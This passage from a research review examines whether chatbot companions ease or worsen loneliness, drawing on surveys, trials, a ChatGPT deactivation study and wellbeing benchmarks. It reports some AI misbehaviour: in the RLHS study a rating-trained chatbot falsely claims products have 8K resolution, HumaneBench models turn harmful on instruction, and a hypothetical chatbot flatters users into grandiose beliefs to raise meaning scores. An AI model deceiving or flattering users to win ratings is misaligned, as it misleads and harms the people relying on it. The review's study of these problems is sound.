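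This is only a correlation, in a small group of people who had all come to harm. The declarations may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to declare their love, and romantic role-play may run longer than other kinds of chat. A few devoted users could account for much of the link. The language model's labels were also imperfect, matching the majority judgment of human readers in about 78% of the cases they checked.

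The logs also can't show whether the same messages lengthen the conversations of people who come to no harm. They do show that very heavy use can coincide with very bad outcomes. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, which would count as a great success by any measure of engagement.

One of these users suspected that the chatbot had deceived them but decided to stay. "A better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight," they wrote to it. Disappointed users, then, don't always leave.

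### Is it addiction?

Some users say they are addicted. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study that compared Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with the rest of life and relapse after attempts to stop. Some people couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or had trouble at work or in relationships because of it. One had chest pain when not chatting. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes similar posts by teenagers struggling to give up companion apps.

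Such posts show that some people feel unable to stop, but not how many, because people who can stop easily rarely post about it. Use looks much more moderate in survey figures for companion users from an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. Only 15% logged on every day, 42% did so a few times a week, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour.

Several psychologists think the word "addiction" is premature. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is too little evidence that people suffer bad consequences or lose the ability to function. A 2026 review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, reached a similar conclusion. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to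 AI chatbots*, people can form bonds that matter to them, but the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

The evidence on chatbot dependence warrants caution. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counted 36 studies of dependence, of which 19 were correlational. Most of those used questionnaires adapted from research on other technologies, which nobody had properly validated for chatbots. In one survey, more than 76% of regular users showed mild to moderate problematic use, a share so high that the questionnaire was probably measuring regular use to a large extent.

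Researchers also mix up the concepts they are trying to measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of emotional dependence, five of which treated it as addiction although they were studying something more like attachment. Yan (2026) likewise warns in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* that reliance, attachment, companionship and dependence are different processes. Yan rates 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence.

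The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of a conversation, which is one part of attachment as psychologists define it, but it did not test two other parts: whether people turned to the chatbot in a crisis and whether they drew confidence from it elsewhere in their lives.

If the sceptics are right, we can rule out addiction, the most frightening explanation for return visits, but that doesn't make the visits a sign of help. Paul isn't addicted to his chatbot in any clinical sense, and neither is the person who stays for another minute out of politeness. People can also return out of habit or because they have no one else to talk to, with or without a diagnosis of addiction.

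### When people return and improve

The best evidence that continued use can do good comes from chatbots made for treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those given the chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms afterwards than those on a waiting list. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) also reports that people felt less lonely after talking to companions.

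Kirk and colleagues also found a hint of benefit in their trial. People who had discussed policy debates with the chatbot for a month were in slightly better emotional health than people who had used it once, but people who had discussed their personal lives for a month were not. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the longer trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the most intimate conversations do the most good.

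The Therabot result is good evidence that the chatbot helped people on average. It doesn't show that those who used it most improved most, because a comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of frequent visits from the effect of having the chatbot at all. The people who recovered fastest may have stopped using it early, and others may have stopped because it didn't help them. Even if its chatbot works, a company would need symptom scores to tell these two groups apart.

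## Does heavy or emotional use make people lonelier?

Critics fear that chatbots make people lonelier, while companion makers hope they make people less lonely. People tend to feel less lonely right after a conversation, but studies lasting weeks or months mostly find no lasting relief, and some find that people who use chatbots more, or for company, end up slightly lonelier. It also matters whether researchers look at heavy use, meaning a lot of time with a chatbot, or emotional use, since someone can spend all day working on spreadsheets with ChatGPT without talking about their feelings.

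### Surveys of lonely users

The simplest approach is to survey people once and compare heavy users with light ones. This can show whether lonely people use chatbots more, but not why. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone's loneliness, and 200 of 1,000 people are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 5% of the others become heavy users, 60 of the 100 heavy users will be lonely (60%), compared with 140 of the other 900 people (about 16%).

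The Gallup survey similarly found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. It can't show whether the AI friend or the loneliness came first.

OpenAI has far more data on behaviour. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional use, such as pet names, requests for support and expressions of affection. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Every sign was more common among the power users, and some were more than twice as common.

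Even among about 6,000 power users, most showed any given sign of emotional use rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people's habits changed little over the three months of the study, though small groups became either more or less emotional in their use.

OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. Power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. The questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the survey can't show whether power users were lonelier. People also chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent all users.

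### Company and wellbeing on Character.AI

*The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, addresses the question more directly. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. It measured wellbeing with six statements, only one of them about loneliness. The others covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, support from other people and a sense of belonging.

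People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than those who used it mainly for something else. This also held when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbot or from their chats. The gap was wider among people who used the app intensively and among those who told it more about themselves, but only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose.

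However, intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. This may be partly because the questionnaire, which the researchers adapted from a scale for Facebook, measures enthusiasm as well as time. People count as intensive users partly for being proud to use chatbots and making them part of their daily routine. In the chat histories, the link with higher wellbeing disappeared.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship, but it didn't seem to make up for what they lacked. If it did, having a small social circle should matter less to people with an AI companion than to people without one. The researchers found no such difference, and their test was precise enough to rule out all but a very small one.

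Stanford HAI covered the study when it appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, but the headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes beyond the evidence. The researchers questioned people only once and acknowledged that those with low wellbeing may be the ones who seek out companions and confide in them most.

### The trial of 981 ChatGPT users

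Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, which spreads lonely people roughly evenly across the groups. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, but only for some of the factors they studied.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a distant, professional one. They also randomly assigned one of three kinds of daily conversation. Some participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

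Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could use it for longer, so the amount of use was not randomly assigned. The trial's best-known finding, that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialized less, is therefore only a correlation, with the same weakness as the survey findings. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it can't account for a breakup in the second week that gives someone both more to talk about and more reason to be lonely.

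The first analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarize, compared the versions and the kinds of conversation separately instead of comparing all nine conditions. It adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT.

| Assigned condition | Compared with | Result in the first analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice | Text | Less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use |
| Neutral voice | Text | The same, but people who used it for longer socialized less and had more problematic use |
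| Personal conversations | Open-ended conversations | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use; no clear difference among longer users |

The summary lists no main effect for practical conversations. In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues no longer claim any of these effects. They report that neither the version of ChatGPT nor the kind of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness, socializing, dependence or problematic use.

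Adjusting for time spent can create misleading differences between groups. If an engaging voice kept everyone talking for half an hour, but only lonely people typed for that long, the half-hour voice users would include both lonely and less lonely people, while the half-hour text users would all be lonely. Comparing the two groups would make voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

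The revised result doesn't prove that the conditions were equally good either. With roughly 330 people for each version of ChatGPT, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, but would usually miss a difference half that size.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks, but they also socialized less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study can't establish whether it caused either change. People may have been busier that month or answered differently the second time they saw the questions.

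### Following people for a year

Researchers can also question the same people repeatedly and see which change comes first. A simple version of this method uses two equations:

$$L_{t+1} = a\,L_t + b\,U_t + \text{other influences}$$
$$U_{t+1} = c\,U_t + d\,L_t + \text{other influences}$$

Here $L_t$ is how lonely a person is at survey $t$, and $U_t$ is how much they use a chatbot socially. If $d$ is positive, loneliness predicts more use later. If $b$ is positive, use predicts more loneliness later, beyond what earlier loneliness predicts. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and use reinforce each other.

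Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found this with one of their two measures. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the months before each survey, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

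People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. These results rely on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not clearly lead to feeling less connected.

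Dunn thinks the broader measure reflects a stable view of oneself, which a chatbot would be slow to change. That is plausible, but a single question is also noisier, and chatbots appeared to do harm only on the single-question measure. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, but not for everything that might drive a person towards a chatbot and away from other people. Fewer than half of the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys.

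The Stanford group also followed up with its Character.AI users after about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 1,182 participants at the start and 439 at the end, of whom 108 had given up the app. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people came to see their chatbot that way only after they had started using it.

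People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. The effect they estimate is tiny. For intensity of use, the link with in-person time was −0.17, and the link between in-person time and wellbeing was about 0.14. The product is about −0.02, so someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would have wellbeing about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower through reduced in-person time.

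The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and wellbeing, so people who lost touch with friends for other reasons and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same figures. Chatbot use in the first survey had no clear direct link with wellbeing a year later. The pathway that the researchers call longitudinal runs from early use to later use and then to wellbeing, but its last step again relies on measurements taken at the same time.

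Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 60% of the original participants had left the website where the researchers recruited them. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, as were people with higher wellbeing. The researchers corrected for these differences but could not correct for any they had not measured.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan et al., 2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires to compare how writing changed among people who had taken up AI companions and similar users who hadn't. Companion users went on to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people, and they expressed more emotion. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between the groups, but the results would still be misleading if people took up a companion just as their lives were getting worse.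 People may also write more about loneliness because talking to a companion has made them more open about it.

### Giving people a companion

The most hopeful results come from experiments in which researchers give people a companion and ask how they feel immediately afterwards. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and three colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot every day. Their average loneliness score fell by about 7.6 points, from 36.6 before the conversations. They had underestimated how much talking to the chatbot would help.

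Part of this drop in loneliness may come from asking people the same question twice in quick succession, with a friendly chat in between. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the group without the companion. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

In other experiments by the same team, the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a paper on why people bond with companions. The paper attributes the relief to "feeling heard".

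The relief does not seem to build up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the Replika users' social health and relationships did not change significantly compared with those of the word-game players. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human said it had affected their relationships more. But seeing the chatbot as human may not have caused those effects, because people reported both themselves and were not assigned to see it that way.

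The trial had about 90 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The larger trials of warm and flattering chatbots, which lasted three or four weeks, also found no clear effect on emotional wellbeing.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) is the most direct test of a chatbot against a person. The participants were 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have few friends. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

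Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness scores fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam left students in a less negative mood than journaling did, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to show care in return when texting a person, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they matter to somebody else.

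The comparison wasn't entirely equal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. A student might also hope to become real friends with a texting partner at the same university, which isn't possible with a chatbot. That would be a reason to prefer human contact, but the result may not apply to strangers who will never meet.

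Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) similarly found that talking to a person reduced loneliness and increased connection more than talking to a chatbot did. They presented the randomized study of 297 people at a conference in May.

Li's trial is also a small test of return visits. When it ended, the students who had texted a person, which had helped most, were the most likely to continue. But students who had used the chatbot were more likely to continue than those who had kept a journal, although the two activities had done equally little for loneliness. A company that compared return rates for only the chatbot and the journal would have wrongly concluded that its product was working.

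### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly show what happens when someone starts using one regularly. To learn how chatbots affect people who already rely on them, researchers can ask those people to stop using them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half of them for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from another device.

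The people who took the longer break became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

| Outcome | Fourteen-day break compared with one-day break |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | Lower (β = −0.10) |
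| Loneliness two weeks later | Lower (β = −0.16) |
| Support from friends and family | Higher (β = 0.10) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | Higher (β = 0.18) |
| Satisfaction with social contact | No clear difference |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Time spent working | No clear difference |

The participants mostly used AI for things other than company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. If a break made these people less lonely, the most likely reason is that they had been asking ChatGPT things they would otherwise have asked a person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues instead.

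Those accounts came from a minority. When Zhao and colleagues asked people in the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. About 19% described seeking more contact with others, but under 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help they would have sought from AI. Slightly more (9%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions, which might come from giving up any absorbing website.

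People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer also benefited more from the break, but those who had spent more time with AI each day did not. This doesn't fit the idea that every extra minute of use does harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of a person's routines, so removing it changes more. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

This trial is the strongest evidence that everyday chatbot use can add to loneliness, but its estimate could easily be too large or due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.03). But the repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than its size suggests, and the simpler analysis they had planned gave similar figures.

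More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%), perhaps because they were offered only $5.71 to stay away from AI, compared with $80 for the longer group. Participants also knew how long their break was. People who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to see more of their friends, and may remember or report doing so. But that expectation would probably have improved their reported mood too, and their reported mood didn't improve.

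The lasting effect is hard to explain. Two weeks after the break, people in the fourteen-day group reported less AI use than the others, but logs from those who shared them showed no clear difference between the groups. People in the fourteen-day group may have kept up contacts they had revived during the break. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered this last survey, so the larger figure of 0.16 deserves more caution than the first.

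The trial also shows a problem with trusting ratings for practical questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe can judge whether dinner was good, and their thumbs-up may be entirely accurate. But if they would otherwise have phoned their mother for the recipe, the rating does not record that lost contact.

### How relief and loneliness fit together

A chatbot can ease loneliness every evening and still leave a person lonelier over the year. Suppose Martin scores 37 for loneliness when he opens the app and 29 when he closes it, a fall about as large as the one in the De Freitas experiment. As he loses touch with his friends, his starting score rises by one point a month. After nine months he opens the app at 46 and closes it at 38. Each chat still lowers his score by eight points, but he now finishes lonelier than he was when he opened the app nine months earlier.

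His ratings would probably stay high, because each conversation helps as much as the first. He might also return more often, because he needs the relief more. Nobody has followed a real user closely enough to record this pattern, and the rise of one point a month is invented. Such a pattern would produce a result like Folk and Dunn's for isolation.

A chatbot's effect on loneliness probably depends on what it replaces. In the De Freitas experiments, the companion did better than alternatives including a video and a journal. In Li's trial, the chatbot did much worse than another student. Zhao and colleagues let participants choose, and on average participants filled some of the gap with other people. Dunn makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, where she says that a starving person with no other food should eat the chips, but nobody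 should let them replace a proper meal.

The companion beat journaling in the De Freitas experiments but only matched it in Li's trial. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is timing. De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness right after a conversation, while Li used a standard loneliness questionnaire at the end of two weeks. Students in Li's trial also felt better after talking to Sam, but that improvement in mood didn't carry over into the later loneliness scores.

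The trials that found no lasting effect are also compatible with those that found small ones. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues report, would usually be too small to detect in a trial of 183 people. It would also be hard to detect in Fang and colleagues' comparisons between versions of ChatGPT, because everyone in their trial used a chatbot and all the groups would have lost any contact it displaced.

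### Who gains and who loses

People who use a chatbot to prepare for human contact have the best prospects. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to one about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI was often more encouraging than real people are, but this did not seem to make the real conversation disappointing. Owen, who practised his call and then rang his brother, is an example.

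The design of the app may also matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a six-week study in which college students who received a companion built to support wellbeing did better emotionally than those who didn't. This doesn't show that they were less lonely, or that an app built mainly to entertain would have the same effect.

The evidence is most worrying for people like Martin, who have few close ties, use a chatbot for company and tell it a great deal. On Character.AI, people who used it for company and confided heavily had especially low wellbeing. High-disclosure conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18% of them involved suicidal thoughts. The main reason may be that people who are already struggling confide in chatbots, rather than that chatbots harm them. Either way, a company's most devoted users can include many who are doing badly.

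In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. A company would normally count that trust as a success.

If Zhao and colleagues are right, long-standing users who mostly want help with work may also lose a little social contact. They are probably the least likely to notice, because they never turned to the chatbot for company and have no reason to connect it with seeing fewer people.

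Researchers know least about severely lonely people. Dunn thinks companions might be valuable for isolated elderly people, and says that whether chatbots help or harm those who are most alone is an urgent question. The existing trials can't settle it. Li's students lived among thousands of possible friends, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it. A two-week break from ChatGPT may prompt someone to call their family for a recipe, but a person with nobody to call might just have less conversation.

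## Do measures of later wellbeing and meaning do better?

Most of the longer loneliness trials asked people about their lives days or weeks after they had started using a chatbot, which gives information that a thumbs rating can't. A company could judge its own product the same way. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the later measure captures that approval doesn't, how easily a chatbot could learn to raise scores without helping anyone, and how much the data costs to collect.

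### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested what happens after people take a chatbot's advice. They had 2,302 adults, representative of the UK population, talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while about one in nine, chosen at random, discussed a hobby instead. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

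Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

The advice had no detectable lasting effect on wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group (−0.09). By the second survey the gap had narrowed to −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores.

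The trial also shows how a later survey can mislead. When the researchers asked whether the advice had made people feel better, those who had followed it answered about a point higher on a 5-point scale than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing scores had improved more as well. The same was true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, or perhaps cheerful people answer more positively. A company that surveyed only its own users would have no such comparison and would probably conclude that its advice worked. Asking users weeks later whether the chatbot helped still measures their approval, so the company has to ask about their lives instead. It also needs a comparison group.

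A comparison group also helps prevent false alarms. Roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short tests of depression or anxiety. Without the hobby group, a critic could have blamed the personal advice for these declines.

The later survey showed a difference between versions of the chatbot. People whose chatbot knew their circumstances had slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up (by 0.05) than people whose chatbot didn't, but their wellbeing was no higher than the hobby group's. Because everybody in the trial talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one was better than doing nothing. The trial also covered only a single conversation, and a filter removed harmful replies before anyone saw them.

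Some products do show benefits on later measures. Anat Schoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a conversational AI, face-to-face therapy or a control group. ReachMD reports that after 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower in the AI group than in the therapy group, on a scale that runs to 21. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*, the investigators still think the AI is probably best used as an addition to treatment or an early step.

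Smaller effects are more likely among people who aren't in distress. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized student trial of Flourish, the wellness app that put no emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. Resilience, mindfulness and flourishing all improved more with the app than without it, but the standardized effects were only 0.04 or 0.05, and each was barely statistically significant.

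Self-reports can also differ when behaviour doesn't. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) compared two versions of a fitness app called Bloom, one with an AI coach and one without. Both groups increased their physical activity by about the same amount, but people with the coach came to think differently about exercise. That change may help them later, but a company that measured only attitudes would have overestimated what the coach had achieved so far.

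### Rating a purchase after it arrives

Waiting weeks for each result makes training slow. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the wait by simulating what happens next.

Their main example is a shopping assistant. A simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer can see a list of products but has to ask the chatbot about their features. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model checks whether the purchase meets the requirement, and the customer then judges the service. The researchers trained one chatbot on these hindsight judgments and another on judgments the simulated customer made before learning the outcome.

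The chatbot trained on immediate judgments learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their results got worse. Liang and colleagues measured results with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

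The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, and then rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
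| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Judged by the first row alone, the chatbots look equally good. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly among people who used the other. This is what we would expect if training a chatbot to get high ratings makes those ratings much less informative.

Ratings given in hindsight are harder to inflate because nothing the chatbot says can change a television's resolution. The model that simulates the outcome is designed not to rely on what the chatbot told the customer, so false promises don't raise the rating. A chatbot could still benefit from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that people usually ring a friend when told to, the chatbot would get credit for telling them to.

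The results depend heavily on simulation. Language models played the customers in training, and the human participants spent none of their own money and learned the outcome within minutes. The researchers also set each requirement before the conversation began. Martin has no fixed requirements for his friendships, and months of chatting might change what he wants from them. Liang and colleagues tested only advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and they concede that longer chains of events would need a more elaborate simulation.

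### Benchmarks that grade replies

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. Several are now presented as measures of how well chatbots support wellbeing. They cost little and can be run without users, because another language model usually grades the answers.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters have a fixed right answer. Many of these come from a standard set of exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and philosophy, so a chatbot can gain points for supporting human flourishing by answering an anatomy question correctly.

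The other questions are requests for advice. A judge model, such as GPT-4o mini, acts as an expert and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as "Is the response actionable?" Each answer adds or subtracts points, and promoting harmful behaviour subtracts so many that the reply scores zero. Judges for other areas of life can also score the reply if they rate it as relevant. Advice on retirement savings, for instance, can gain or lose points for its comments on family.

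The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven area scores and takes the seventh root, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. The highest-scoring model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall but 43 on faith.

Advice scores differ surprisingly little between good and bad models. On relationship questions, o3 scored 89 and Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that did very badly on the exam questions, scored 83. On happiness, the tiny model scored slightly higher than o3 (58 against 56). The judge probably gives high scores for a supportive manner that even a weak model can produce, though small models may in fact give relationship advice almost as good as large models do.

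The scores also depend on whose idea of a good life the designers use. Hilliard and colleagues started from a framework by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who regards religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a main component of it, and added faith as a separate component. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a further version that scores replies from a Christian perspective. A secular user might want faith left out of the scores.

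HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, gives a chatbot 800 scenarios and scores its replies from −1 to 1 on eight principles (see Rumage, 2025, on its launch). GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the replies, according to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025). People also scored some replies by hand to check the models' scores, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmark*.

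The makers tested 15 models under ordinary conditions, with an instruction to put users' wellbeing first, and with an instruction to disregard it. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the instruction to put wellbeing first raised scores by 16% on average. When told to disregard wellbeing, ten models began to behave harmfully. This matters because any company that builds a companion on someone else's model can write such instructions. Only four models held up well under that instruction, and two of them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry about using an OpenAI judge on OpenAI models.

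Both benchmarks can catch problems that user approval misses, since a judge can mark down a reply that takes the user's side without good reason. But they grade replies, not what happens to users, so they share the weakness of scores for written duties. A chatbot could earn full marks for telling Martin to see his friends and then keep him talking. HumaneBench's maker wrote in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that the benchmark tests single replies, and that questions about dependence need methods that follow patterns over time.

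Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes more than 800 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour, many suggested by clinicians and teachers. A language model scores simulated conversations, and human experts review its work. The company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide risk, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, and did worse on eating disorders, where warning signs can look like ordinary dieting. Clinicians are better able than most users to notice such signs, but role plays and simulated conversations involve no real user whose later wellbeing could be measured.

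Companies could easily inflate benchmark scores by training on them. One added instruction raised HumaneBench scores by 16%, and nobody knows whether it would have made any user better off. A chatbot trained this way could learn to end every reply with an actionable step and a kind word about family, whether or not the user needed either.

### A feeling of meaning

Some people would rather measure whether a chatbot adds meaning to its users' lives. Nobody appears to have published a trial that selected or trained a chatbot on users' reports of meaning and then followed what happened in their lives.

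The study closest to this question is *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, an experiment with 2,922 people. Researchers instructed one chatbot to help people savour good experiences, a second to help them thank a friend or relative, a third to ask what gave their lives meaning, and a fourth to help them retell their life as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four raised reported meaning and life satisfaction and reduced anxiety and low mood. According to the project's Stanford University website, these gains are short-term and the findings don't apply to all emotional support from AI.

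The experiment shows that a conversation can raise how meaningful people say their lives are. That is encouraging if their lives have really become more meaningful, but it also suggests how a company could inflate the measure. Retelling your life as a hero's journey may help you cope with illness or losing a job. The same technique might raise scores even more among people who want to believe that they have been chosen to save the world.

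A chatbot trained to raise reported meaning could therefore learn to tell people that their ideas are momentous. This is an inference, since nobody has run that training. But some users have already come to believe this about their ideas while talking to a chatbot, including the recruiter in Toronto and several people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied. While the belief is strongest, a person might well give the top answer to "I understand my life's meaning". They might also report no regret, like most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs.

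In an invented example, a company chooses between two versions of a chatbot by how much each raises users' average meaning score on a seven-point scale. The honest version helps 100 of every 1,000 users revive a friendship or a neglected interest, and their scores rise by half a point. The grandiose version persuades 30 of every 1,000 that they have made a great discovery, and their scores rise by two points. Nobody else's score changes. The average rises by 0.05 with the honest version and 0.06 with the grandiose one, so the company would pick the grandiose one.

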